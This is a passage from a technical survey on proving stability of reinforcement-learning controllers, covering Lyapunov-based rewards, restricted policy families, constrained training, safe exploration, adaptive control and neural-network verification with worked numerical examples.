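2. Every step costs at least βV(x), which is therefore at least (1 − γ(1 − λ))J(x).
3. Putting this into the Bellman equation gives J(x') ≤ (1 − λ)J(x), so the optimal cost shrinks by at least a fraction λ per step.

The discount factor cancels out of the decay rate but still affects the bound on the initial error. If V = |x|², λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees that the error falls below 2% of its starting value within 96 steps, provided the system starts close enough to the target.

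Rewards used in practice often include other terms that can undo the result. For example, the proof still works with a penalty on control effort only if the penalty is small enough. Near the target with λ = 0.1, the penalty on the known controller's effort can be at most about 9.9 times that controller's βV term when γ = 0.99, but only 0.9 times when γ = 0.9. A trained policy that stays within a fixed distance of the optimal one keeps the error bounded but may not reach the target.

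In a test on a simulated mass, a policy trained with PPO stayed within the theoretical bound from 2,000 starting states. A simulated humanoid also converged to a walking gait, but the theorem covers convergence to a point, not to a repeating motion with impacts.

*CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) used rewards of this type to train walking policies for a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The policies were more robust than the baseline and did not need the Lyapunov function or the reference motion after training. *Terrain Consistent Reference-Guided RL for Humanoid Navigation Autonomy* (2026) used a related reward, with one term that favors a small V and another that favors a decreasing V. The second term rewards the robot for moving towards its reference even when it is far away, so the reward is less sparse than a bonus for entering a goal region.

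When the designer knows the plant's equations, some changes to the cost are certain to preserve stability. Rai, Mou and Anderson (2025), in *Performance Index Shaping for Closed-loop Optimal Control*, start from a solved problem and derive extra cost terms for which they can write down the new optimal policy directly. Suppose the input sets the state's rate of change and the cost is x² + u², so the optimal policy is u = −x. Adding θx⁴ + θ²x⁶/4 to the cost changes the policy to

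u = −x − θx³/2

This policy is globally asymptotically stable for every θ ≥ 0. A larger θ strengthens the response to large errors and barely changes it near the target, so the designer can adjust the speed without risking stability.

Under all these methods, the policy can still let V rise and incur the penalty. A designer can instead constrain the policy itself by forbidding inputs that don't reduce V.

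### Turning a list of requirements into a reward

Specifications usually contain several requirements, and designers often balance them by hand. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* uses a position reward with a wide peak and a narrow one. For a horizontal error of d metres, the baseline policy's reward includes a fixed multiple of

0.6e^(−0.5d²) + 0.4e^(−20d²)

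Moving from 1 m to 0.5 m raises the first term, the wide peak, by 0.17 and the second, the narrow peak, by 0.003. Moving from 0.2 m to 0.1 m raises them by 0.009 and 0.15. The wide peak therefore rewards the drone for coming closer, and the narrow peak rewards it for removing the last of the error, where the wide peak is almost flat.

The designers also ended episodes in which the drone flew too fast. For slow inspection flights, they cut the speed limit to a quarter of the baseline. Over 100 trials of each policy, the steady-state error was about 2%. The tuning rules come from intuition and experiment, so they don't guarantee the same accuracy on another drone.

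Other researchers generate the reward from a formal specification. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Functions using STL*, use signal temporal logic, a language for requirements with time limits. Its robustness score measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula, and they turn the scores of partial trajectories into rewards. A drawback is that if a combined formula takes the score of its worst part, improving any other part does not change the score.

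Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, keep the requirements separate and rank them, with safety first, then the target, then comfort. Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements. The potential is the sum of these products. Suppose a car is safe (1), halfway to meeting its target (0.5) and fairly comfortable (0.8). Its potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.9. If the car hits a wall, its safety score drops to 0 and so does every other term, so comfort cannot make up for a crash.

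The training reward is a basic reward of 1 for each step at the target plus the change in this potential. Berducci and colleagues prove that adding this change doesn't alter the optimal policy for episodes without discounting. However, the added terms sum to the final potential minus the initial one, so by Bahrpeyma's condition, the proof holds only if the designer gives all final states the same potential.

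Even then, the optimal policy may not put safety first, because training still maximises the average return over episodes, which can favour a faster route with rare crashes.

Berducci and colleagues judge policies with a separate score that gives 1 point for safety, half a point for the target and up to a quarter point for comfort. An episode scores 1.5 or more exactly when it meets both the safety and target requirements, so, as with σ, reaching a threshold implies that the specification is met. The later version, *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), reports faster learning and better scores than competing methods on eight simulated tasks. It also reports transferring driving policies to small real race cars.

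The size of each reward matters as well as its rank. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives reward weights that make the optimal policy reach a target set while avoiding forbidden states, for plants without noise. The penalty for entering a forbidden state must exceed the reward for arriving, which must exceed the total penalty accumulated on the way. If the reward for arriving is 1 and the journey can use up to 50 units of fuel, the penalty per unit must be less than 0.02, or staying put could score higher than going. Each episode ends on arrival, so the result doesn't cover staying in the target set.

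The theorem also excludes rewards for getting closer to the target, so the learner gets no positive feedback until it arrives. Ni and colleagues address this by training on easier versions of the task first and reusing those policies. The easier tasks also provide the bound on the cost of reaching the target, which the designer can calculate only after finding a policy that already satisfies the constraints.

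## Building stability into the policy or its training

Whatever the reward, training can still return a policy that incurs the penalties and lets the plant's state diverge. A designer can limit this risk by restricting the inputs the learner may apply, the policies it can represent or the policies that training may accept. The designer can also put a controller with its own stability proof between the policy and the plant. A stronger guarantee generally requires more knowledge of the plant.

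### Only inputs that reduce a Lyapunov function

For the doubling plant, x' = 2x + u, any input between −1.1x and −2.9x reduces the distance to the target by at least 10%. If the learner can choose only from this range, the error shrinks this way at every step, even when the learner explores at random or has learned something wrong.

The guarantee still depends on the plant. If the actuator is 4% stronger than modelled, the strongest permitted input, −2.9x, moves the state to about −1.02x, so the error can grow. Narrowing the permitted range to between −1.3x and −1.7x keeps the loop stable for any actuator between 0.77 and 1.76 times its modelled strength, but gives the learner less freedom.

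All permitted policies must reduce the same Lyapunov function, because switching between individually stable policies can still make the error grow. The loop a' = 0.5a + 2b, b' = 0.5b from the second section is stable, and so is its mirror image, a' = 0.5a, b' = 2a + 0.5b. But a learner that alternates between them can make the error grow about 4.5-fold every two steps.

Perkins and Barto tested this design on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the pendulum has to swing back and forth to gain energy. In their units, the pendulum has an energy of 2 when upright at rest, and from any state with that energy it coasts towards the upright position without torque. Its energy changes at a rate equal to torque times velocity, so a torque in the direction of motion adds energy. The Lyapunov function is 2 minus the current energy.

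The most restricted learner chose once per second between two rules, which push in the direction of motion with full or half torque and push less hard near points where the torque would balance gravity. Either rule adds at least a fixed amount of energy per second, so every sequence of choices reaches the goal by a known deadline. Perkins and Barto compared this learner with three others that had less built-in knowledge. They trained each kind 25 times, for 20,000 trials, and stopped any trial that lasted more than 900 steps:

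| Available choices | Success in first 10 tests | Average time in last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising torques | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Energy-raising and constant torques | 96.0% | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torques | 82.4% | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torques and a linear controller | 50.4% | 18.7 s | timed out |

The restricted learner beat the fixed full-torque rule, which takes 24.8 seconds, but was 12% slower than the learner in the last row. A fast swing-up sometimes needs torque against the motion. The pendulum gains little energy while it turns round, so it helps to brake hard, turn early and spend more time moving fast. The restriction forbids this because braking temporarily lowers the energy. The learner in the last row could also keep pushing at the end of the swing-up, when the others had to coast.

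Random exploration can hide the lack of a guarantee. The learner with both kinds of torque picked a random rule in 10% of its training steps, so it was certain to gain enough energy eventually. Its longest training trial took 81 seconds, but some of its tests, which had no random choices, timed out.

The proof also assumes that the pendulum has no friction. If friction exerts a torque of b times the velocity, full torque adds energy only while the speed is below 0.225/b. A pendulum with almost enough energy passes the bottom at a speed of about 2, so it would lose energy there if b were above about 0.11. An engineer would have to measure the friction before relying on the deadline.

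### A trusted backup controller

A stabilising policy is often easier to find than a Lyapunov function. Osinenko, Yaremenko and Malaniya (2022), in *On stabilizing reinforcement learning without Lyapunov functions*, propose a method that needs only the policy, which serves as a backup. At every step, the algorithm checks whether the critic's estimate of the remaining cost has fallen by at least a set amount:

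1. If it has, the learner updates the critic and applies its own input, with a limit on how far each may change.
2. If it hasn't, the backup policy chooses the input, and the algorithm searches for new critic weights. The new estimate may not be higher than the old one at the current state, and it must fall fast enough under the backup policy.

The designer gives the estimate a lower bound that increases with distance from the target. Because of this bound, the estimate can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever, so the state must eventually enter a small ball around the target. If the estimate starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.1 per step, the state enters the ball within 100 steps.

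The argument assumes that the controller samples often enough and that the critic can represent any positive multiple of some Lyapunov function for the backup policy. The designer does not need to know this function. A smaller multiple lowers the estimate but also makes it fall more slowly, so the search may find no weights that meet both requirements when the state is close to the target. This limits how small the final ball can be.

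Osinenko and colleagues only outline the stability proof, and a critic of fixed size may not be flexible enough to meet the assumption. The method can also reduce performance, because a useful input that temporarily raises the estimate triggers the backup.

### Policies that are stable for every setting of the weights

A designer can also choose a family of policies in which every member stabilises the plant. Training can then adjust the weights freely. For the doubling plant, one such family works as follows:

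1. Compare two states, x and y. If the policy's input always falls by between 1.1 and 2.9 units for each unit that the state rises, the next states are at most 0.9|x − y| apart.
2. If the input is also zero at the target, the target is an equilibrium, and every other trajectory converges to it.
3. To keep the slope in this range, write the policy as

u = −1.1x − w₁ tanh(a₁x)/a₁ − w₂ tanh(a₂x)/a₂ − …

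Here tanh is an S-shaped function whose slope is 1 at zero and between 0 and 1 elsewhere. If the w's are positive and add up to less than 1.8, the policy meets the condition in step 1.

4. Compute the w's from unrestricted numbers r₁, r₂ and so on:

wᵢ = 1.8e^(rᵢ)/(1 + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + …)

This makes every w positive and keeps their sum below 1.8.

Training adjusts the r's and the non-zero a's. Even with random values, the error shrinks by at least 10% per step. These policies are monotone, meaning the input always falls as the state rises. The designer needs to know the range of the plant's slopes, but not its exact equation. The actuator must also have enough range, because if it saturates, the input stops changing with the state and the plant can diverge.

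This family can approximate the LQR policy, u ≈ −1.62x, as closely as necessary on any bounded range, so the restriction causes almost no loss in performance in this example. For other plants, the best policy may lie outside the family.

Power grids suit monotone policies because the direction of the plant's response is known. In the voltage controllers that Lale and colleagues tested, a neural network g adjusts reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that oscillates between source and load and affects the voltage. The update is q' = q + g(v), where q is the reactive power and v the voltage at each connection point. In a linear approximation of the grid with everything else constant,

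v' = v + Xg(v)

where the matrix X describes how reactive power at one point changes the voltage at every other. Let each controller see only its own voltage and lower q as that voltage rises. The voltages then converge if all slopes of g stay between two negative limits, with the steeper limit smaller in size than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of X.

With two connection points and an X whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, 2), a slope of −0.9 would be stable for either controller alone. Together, the controllers make the error grow by about 36% per step, because each also reacts to voltage changes that the other is already correcting. The pair needs a slope less steep than −0.76, so the designer needs an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of X. The design also loses any benefit from sharing measurements between controllers.

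For linear plants, the Youla parameterisation includes every stabilising linear policy. It starts with one known stabilising policy, such as u = −1.5x, and adds the output of a stable filter. The filter's input is the model's prediction error, which is the measured state minus the predicted state. If the model is exact, this error comes only from disturbances, so the filter's output can't affect its own input and no stable filter can destabilise the loop.

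For example, let the filter be y' = 0.8y plus the latest prediction error, with y starting at the same value as x. Adding 0.3y to −1.5x then gives the policy u = −1.2x. The unstable policy u = −0.9x would need a filter that multiplies y by 1.1 at each step. That filter is unstable, so the family excludes it.

This guarantee depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If the actuator is 10% stronger than modelled, the prediction error also contains 10% of the previous input. A filter that multiplies the error by k then destabilises the loop when k is above 5, although any k would be safe with an exact model.

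*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* describes another construction, which changes the plant's coordinates and then restricts the signs of the network's weights. Suitable coordinates may not exist, particularly for nonlinear plants with many state variables.

### Penalties and constraints in training

When no suitable family is available, a designer can train an ordinary network and add a stability condition to the training objective. The effect depends on whether the condition is added as a penalty or a constraint.

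Take the doubling plant at γ = 0.2, where the optimal policy diverges. Let training choose k in u = −kx, starting from x = 1, and require x² to fall to at most 0.81 in the first step. The training objective is the discounted cost plus a weight β times any excess above 0.81:

| β | Best policy | Factor on the state per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62x | 1.38 |
| 0.2 | −0.74x | 1.26 |
| 0.7 | −1.04x | 0.96 |
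| 0.83 or more | −1.1x | 0.90 |

At β = 0.2, the penalty improves the policy but leaves the loop unstable. At β = 0.7, the loop is stable but does not achieve the required decrease. A constraint would exclude every policy with k below 1.1, regardless of its cost.

Many algorithms handle a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls when the policy satisfies it by a margin. In this example, the multiplier would settle at about 0.83. The policy may still violate the constraint during training, and afterwards too if the multiplier never settles.

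Lale and colleagues use a multiplier with a learned model of the plant. Their Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Nikolay Krasovsky, measures how far the plant will move in the next step:

V(x) = (x − x')ᵀM(x − x')

Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in the current state changes the next state under the policy. V falls if JᵀMJ − M ≺ 0 at every state. This is the matrix inequality for linear plants, except that J can now vary with the state. For the power grid, M is chosen to be the inverse of X.

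The condition needs a margin to cover errors in the learned model. In the doubling plant under u = −1.5x, J is 0.5. If the modelled effects of the state and the input may each be wrong by up to ε, J may be wrong by up to 2.5ε. The loop is therefore certain to be stable only if ε is below 0.2. Steeper policies amplify errors in the modelled effect of the input, so they need a more accurate model.

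During training, the algorithm evaluates the condition at a batch of states and adjusts the multiplier according to the worst result. Lale and colleagues prove that the real loop is stable if training converges, the batch is dense enough and the model is accurate enough. They leave open whether training converges for general nonlinear plants.

Their grid test used a model of a Southern California distribution line with 56 connection points. Over 24 hours, the constrained policy kept all voltages between 11.4 and 12.6 kV, while DDPG without the stability condition let some go outside this range.

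### Lyapunov conditions without a plant model

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, use a multiplier without any model. Their critic learns a candidate Lyapunov function L, whose output can't be negative because it is a sum of squares. Instead of requiring L to fall at every state, they impose one inequality on averages over the sampled steps:

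average change in L ≤ −α · average cost

where α is a positive constant. They prove that the expected cost converges to zero if the inequality holds for the distribution of states over an infinite run, and if training can start from every state in the region of interest.

The proof relies heavily on this assumption. Once a loop has settled into a steady pattern, L rises as much as it falls, so its average change is zero. The inequality then holds only if the average cost is also zero, which is nearly the theorem's conclusion.

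With finite data, the inequality can hold for a loop that never converges. For example, an error might halve at each step from 1 to 1/32 and then oscillate at that size forever. If L and the cost both equal x² and α = 0.1, the initial fall in L is large enough to satisfy the inequality for about 8,900 steps. The cart-pole experiments used episodes of only 250 steps, so each episode contained a new initial transient.

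The experiments were still encouraging. One task simulated three genes that suppress one another in a ring, which makes their protein levels oscillate. The policy had to make one protein's level follow a reference. In ten training runs each, soft actor-critic sometimes failed to find a working policy, while Han and colleagues' method found one every time and also followed references absent from training. On a Half-Cheetah that had to run at 1 m/s, the two algorithms reached similar costs, so the added condition had little effect on performance there.

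Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty with a fixed weight. Their method learns a Lyapunov function from stored data, including data from earlier versions of the policy. This makes training more efficient, but the inputs recorded after each step may differ from those the current policy would choose. Gill and Constantiescu therefore let the function depend on both state and input, and calculate its value at the next state with the current policy's input.

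On a simulated pendulum, Gill and Constantiescu's version of soft actor-critic reached the highest reward in the fewest steps among five algorithms, each trained ten times, and brought the pendulum closest to upright. The learned function still rose at some states along the test trajectories, though less often than the functions from two earlier methods. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that the method "currently lacks theoretical support", and they had not tested it on hardware. The designer has to tune the penalty's weight and the required rate of decrease by hand.

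### Learning inside a safe region

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, enforce the condition before a policy runs on the plant. They start with a rough model, a candidate Lyapunov function V and a policy that is known to stabilise at least a small region. A Gaussian process then learns the rough model's errors. This is a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bound, which is narrow near the data and wider elsewhere. Each round of learning has four steps:

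1. Adjust the policy to lower its predicted cost, with a penalty based on how V would change in the worst case that the error bounds allow.
2. Find the largest set of the form V ≤ c on which V falls even in the worst case.
3. Choose the state and input in this set about which the model is least certain, provided that the worst-case next state is also in the set. Drive the plant there with the current policy, apply the input and measure the result.
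4. Update the Gaussian process with the measurement.

The check in step 2 enforces the stability that the penalty in step 1 only encourages. If the safe set shrinks, the engineer can return to the previous policy. The current policy is also the backup during exploration, so the method doesn't need a separate controller that works everywhere.

In the experiment, V was the policy's estimated cost-to-go. A discounted cost-to-go may not be a Lyapunov function, but the check would then reject it.

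The proof assumes a plant without random disturbances, limits on how steeply the plant and policy can respond, and error bounds that hold at all states simultaneously with a stated probability. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. In their rough model, the mass was too low and there was no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown but still lay within the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

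They used narrower error bounds than the theory requires, because the theoretical bounds were too conservative for efficient learning. The resulting probability applies to each state separately, not to the whole region. The method also cannot try any input that might take the system out of the safe set, even if trying it would have led to a better policy.

### A learned policy above an adaptive controller

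Even a correct guarantee can stop holding if the plant changes after training. Vernade and colleagues address this by splitting the controller into two levels. A learned policy at the upper level chooses the desired joint angles, and an adaptive controller at the lower level turns them into torques and adjusts its own gains.

The lower level uses model-reference adaptive control, which adjusts the gains so that the joint behaves like a reference model chosen by the designer. A plant with one state shows how the adjustment works:

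rate of change of x = ax + u

The coefficient a is unknown. The policy is u = −kx + r, where r is the reference, and the desired response m follows

rate of change of m = −m + r

The plant would match this model if k were equal to k* = a + 1. With e = x − m for the tracking error, subtracting the two equations gives

rate of change of e = −e − (k − k*)x

Let V = e² + (k − k*)²/Γ, where Γ is a positive adaptation rate. If the controller changes k at the rate Γex, the terms with k − k* cancel, and V changes at the rate −2e². The tracking error therefore converges to zero if the reference is bounded. The controller doesn't need the value of a, and k doesn't have to reach k*. In practice, measurements are discrete, which adds terms that the designer has to control, for example by keeping Γ small.

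The proof depends on the assumption, called the matching assumption, that some setting of the gains makes the plant behave exactly like the reference model. In an example from Vernade and colleagues, a joint has a natural frequency of 1 radian per second, and its damping ratio suddenly drops from 10 to 0.1. The reference model has a natural frequency of 10 radians per second and a damping ratio of 1. The control input is the sum of the reference, the angle and the velocity, each multiplied by a gain. Before the drop, the ideal gains are 100, −99 and 0. Afterwards, only the velocity gain has to change, to −19.8. The controller adjusted its gains and continued to follow the reference.

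Matching fails if, for example, a flexible gearbox between the motor and the joint adds motion that these weights can't cancel. Unmodelled dynamics of this kind destabilised the adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues studied.

For the Half-Cheetah, Vernade and colleagues trained the upper policy for a million steps with a fixed lower controller. It performed about as well as a policy that chose the torques directly. They then deployed both and, after 200,000 steps, halved the damping of all six joints, as lubrication might do. The direct policy became much worse, and the fixed lower controller helped only slightly. With an adaptive lower controller, the robot ran well again, even though they had not retrained the upper policy.

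The linear guarantee doesn't extend to the experiment. Ground contact made the joints deviate so far from the linear reference model that the usual tracking error was useless, so the researchers replaced it with one-step prediction error. They also adapted only the velocity gain, because they knew only the damping would change. A heavier leg would require adapting other gains too.

A stable lower level doesn't make the whole loop stable. If the lower level gives x' = 0.5x + 0.5r, the state converges to any constant reference r. But if the upper policy sets r = 2x, the closed loop is x' = 1.5x, which diverges. Limiting the references to between −1 and 1 keeps the state bounded, but it may not settle.

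### Contraction for moving references

A lower controller may have to follow paths that nobody specified during its design. Contraction allows one proof to cover all of these paths. A closed loop is contracting if any two trajectories with the same external inputs approach each other exponentially. If the desired path is one of these trajectories, all the others converge to it.

The distance between trajectories may need weights, like those in the Lyapunov function a² + 8b² from the second section. A contraction metric M(x) lets these weights vary with the state.

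An earlier method, which its developers call C3M, trains a metric and a policy to meet the contraction condition at each state. This doesn't minimise the total tracking error along a path. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* combines the two aims:

1. Learn an approximate model of the plant from recorded data.
2. Use the model to train a network that produces a metric M for each state, with a penalty for violating the contraction condition under the current policy.
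3. Hold the metric network fixed and train the policy with PPO. The reward is 1/(1 + dᵀMd), where d is the difference between the actual and desired states.
4. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

Contraction alone may not meet a specification. In the experiments, the target contraction rate was 0.5 per second, and the metric's eigenvalues were to stay between 0.1 and 10. Even if the contraction condition held everywhere, the error could be as large as 10e^(−0.5t) times its initial value. This bound would allow the error to grow up to tenfold at first, and would fall below 2% of the initial error only after 12.4 seconds. The reward therefore also has to favour a small error along the whole path.

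The researchers compared the methods on four simulated vehicles whose equations the learners didn't know. The table gives the accumulated tracking error relative to the initial error, so lower is better:

| Vehicle | Contraction-aware | C3M | PPO | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 4 states | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.56 | 9.6 |
| Planar aircraft with two rotors, 6 states | 7.49 | 29.6 | 12.7 | 17.7 |
| Landing drone, 6 states | 2.47 | 2.63 | 2.64 | 5.7 |
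| Quadrotor, 10 states | 5.55 | 6.97 | 5.84 | 5.79 |

The clearest gain was on the planar aircraft, where the error was 41% lower than with PPO. On the quadrotor, the differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

The new method also depended less on the quality of the model. When the researchers replaced 100,000 widely spread samples with 10,000 samples near the reference paths, the new method's error on the car rose to 1.47, while C3M's rose to 10.8. C3M trains its policy directly on the learned model, but the new method uses that model only to produce the metric.

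The convergence theorem applies to the policy that maximises the reward exactly, and it assumes that a contracting policy exists. PPO only approximates that policy, and the reward encourages contraction without enforcing it. An engineer who needs a guarantee for the trained network therefore has to verify that network separately.

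## Proving that a trained policy is stable

Once training ends, the policy is a fixed rule, so the closed loop is an ordinary dynamical system and Lyapunov's method applies to it, but finding a Lyapunov function is difficult. A common approach is to train a second neural network as a candidate and then use software to prove that it meets Lyapunov's conditions at every state in a region. Other methods check only how steeply the policy's output changes with its input, or estimate stability from recorded runs.

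### Training a candidate on its own failures

The designer can build some of the conditions into the candidate V. For example, Long and colleagues add a small multiple of |x|² to terms such as |φ(x) − φ(0)|, where φ is a network's output. The sum is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever the network's weights. Training then only has to make V decrease:

1. Sample states from a box around the target, simulate a step from each, and train V to reduce any violation of V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). Here κ is a required rate of decrease, such as 0.1.
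2. Search for counterexamples by starting from many states in the box and moving each in the direction that makes the violation worse.
3. Add the counterexamples to the training data and return to step 1.
4. When the search finds no more, run a verifier, a program that tries to prove the condition for the whole region. If it returns a counterexample, go back to step 3.

The search in step 2 proves nothing, but it is cheap and saves running the slower verifier on a candidate that is clearly wrong.

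The policy can stay fixed during this process or train together with V. Joint training can repair a policy for which no V would work, but the certificate then applies to the new policy, not the one that reinforcement learning produced. Joint training also needs a good starting point. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that without one, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them.

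### Reading off the region of attraction

A tutorial by several of the same researchers, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives the condition to verify in discrete time. The designer picks a box and a level ρ. Every state x in the box must then satisfy at least one of these:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x' is also in the box

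If so, the states in the box with V below ρ are certified to be in the region of attraction. The argument is the same as in the second section, except that the state must also not jump out of the box, because the verifier hasn't checked the states outside it.

The doubling plant, x' = 2x + u, shows how this works when the actuator clips the policy u = −1.5x to between −1 and 1. With V = x², κ = 0.1 and a box from −2 to 2, V falls by at least 10% per step when |x| is at most 0.951, so the largest usable ρ is about 0.905. The certified region runs from −0.951 to 0.951, while the true region of attraction runs from −1 to 1. Lowering κ to 0.01 extends the certified region to ±0.995. The proof would fail if V had to decrease in the whole box, because the state diverges from any start with |x| above 1.

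In continuous time, V must instead fall at a rate of at least κV, and the motion must not point out of the box wherever the certified region touches one of its sides.

### Bounds over a whole box

To cover infinitely many states, a verifier bounds the stability condition over a whole box of states at once. Bounding each term separately often gives too wide a range. Suppose that x' = 2x + u, where u = −1.5x and x lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Then 2x lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and u between −0.3 and −0.15. Adding these ranges puts x' between −0.1 and 0.25, which doesn't rule out growth, although the true range is 0.05 to 0.1. The sum is too wide because it allows x to be 0.2 in one term and 0.1 in the other.

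The verifier α,β-CROWN instead carries straight-line upper and lower bounds through the calculation. Both terms remain multiples of the same x, so they combine to 0.5x. Curved or bent functions need an approximation. The ReLU, a function common in neural networks, outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. For z between −1 and 1, it lies between zero and the line (z + 1)/2, with a gap of 0.5 at z = 0. If the verifier splits the range at zero, the ReLU is straight on each half and the gap disappears.

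When the bounds on a box are inconclusive, the verifier splits the box in two, preferably along the state variable that affects the bound most, and tries again. According to Li and colleagues' tutorial, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a time-out, and a time-out doesn't mean that the policy is unstable.

Earlier work often used dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers. It either proves that no counterexample exists or returns a possible one that may be wrong by a small tolerance.

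### The states next to the target

Both kinds of software have trouble close to the target. V doesn't change at the target itself, so if the bounds there have any slack, the software can't rule out a small increase. With the simple ranges above, the verifier can only prove that the error shrinks on intervals whose upper end is less than 1.25 times the lower end. It takes 21 such intervals to cover the range from 0.01 to 1, and no finite number reaches zero. Li and colleagues' two-stage method has a further problem because its network's V need not be exactly zero at the target, which makes small violations nearby unavoidable.

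Researchers therefore usually leave out a small set around the target, such as the states with V below a low level c₁. In continuous time, a trajectory that enters this set can't leave, because V is decreasing at the boundary. The proof then gives practical stability with a known bound on the final error. In discrete time, the state could jump out of the set in one step, so the verifier also has to check where states in the set go next. For example, if a policy on the doubling plant gives no input while |x| is below 0.01, the error can grow to almost 0.02 before the policy acts.

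When a solver leaves out states near the target, a separate check can sometimes cover them. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a simulated controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. The solver dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions over the chosen domain, and the loop's linearisation covered the states near the target. The linearisation's eigenvalues all had real parts of −7.48 or lower, so small errors die out quickly. In general, the two results cover the whole domain only if the linear argument is valid throughout the set that the solver left out. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports a method that guarantees the conditions at all states in the verified domain, including those near the target.

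### Functions that may rise for a few steps

A learned policy may have to move away from its target first, as in Perkins and Barto's pendulum task. It is then hard to find a V that falls at every step. The generalized Lyapunov functions that Long and colleagues use only have to fall on a weighted average over the next M steps:

(σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x)

Here x₁ to x_M are the next M states after x. The weights σ can depend on x, but they can't be negative, and their average must be at least 1.

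If the inequality holds, at least one of the next M values of V must be lower than the current one. The same argument applies from that state, so V falls along a sequence of states at most M steps apart. Between these states, a limit on how steeply the closed loop responds keeps the state from growing too much.

For example, a² + b² isn't an ordinary Lyapunov function for the loop a' = 0.5a + 2b, b' = 0.5b from the second section. It is a generalized Lyapunov function with M = 5, σ₅ = 5 and the other weights zero, because the squared distance from the target after five steps is at most 40% of its initial value, wherever the loop starts.

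For policies from reinforcement learning, Long and colleagues start with the learned value function, which already estimates the remaining cost. One extra network corrects it, and another chooses the weights at each state. They applied this to two simulated swing-up tasks:

| Task | Policies | M | Random test states | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, soft actor-critic, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 100% |
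| Pole on a cart | soft actor-critic, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

TD-MPC plans with a learned model. On the cart, the PPO policy failed to stabilise the pole from some starting states. On one workstation, training a certificate took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart.

Tests at random states don't prove stability, although Long and colleagues describe these results as certifying it. At 95% confidence, violations could occur at up to 0.03% of the pendulum's states. The tests also left out a ball around the target, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart. A cart that came to rest almost half a metre from its target could therefore pass.

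### Region sizes, run times and dimension

For formal proofs, Long and colleagues trained new policies together with V and verified them with α,β-CROWN. The policies were small networks with eight units per layer, the weights σ were fixed, and M was at most 3. The table gives the volume of the certified region and its share of the box:

| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 states | 42.9 (7%) | 76.7 (13%) | 89.6 (16%) |
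| Vehicle on a circular path, 2 states | 21.8 (61%) | 23.4 (65%) | 23.9 (66%) |
| Planar quadrotor, 6 states | 103 (3.8%) | 109 (4.0%) | 114 (4.2%) |

Looking three steps ahead doubled the pendulum's certified region but enlarged the others by only about 10%. Verification also took longer, because the software had to bound every intermediate state. The state may leave the certified region for a few steps before it returns, so certifying the region no longer proves by itself that the system avoids unsafe states outside it. The proofs apply to models that advance in steps of 0.05 seconds, with the rates of change held constant during each step.

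In continuous time, Li and colleagues' two-stage method produced regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. It uses Vladimir Zubov's idea of a function that is zero at the target and rises to 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. The first stage trains on samples from both sides of the estimated edge and enlarges the box when converging trajectories leave it. The second stage removes the counterexamples. On the systems that the researchers could verify, their extended version of α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal, partly because it adjusted the level of V during verification instead of repeating the proof for many levels.

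Even with these improvements, the number of boxes to check can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, just as the number of points in a test grid does. A verifier can leave boxes large where V falls by a wide margin, but this may not reduce their number enough.

Training also becomes harder as the number of state variables grows, because random samples rarely land inside the region of attraction. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, but a six-dimensional ball fills only 8% of its box and a twelve-dimensional ball 0.03%. For a pole on a cart, which has only four state variables, Li and colleagues' final region filled less than 1% of the training box.

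One remedy is to train networks that are easier to verify. The bounds from α,β-CROWN change smoothly enough with the network's weights that training can improve them directly. Li and colleagues' tutorial reports that α,β-CROWN verified a planar quadrotor policy trained this way five times as fast as one trained on counterexamples.

### Disturbances, uncertain plants and moving references

The proofs so far assume an exact model without disturbances. To include a bounded disturbance w, the verifier can treat it as an extra input and check that

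V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

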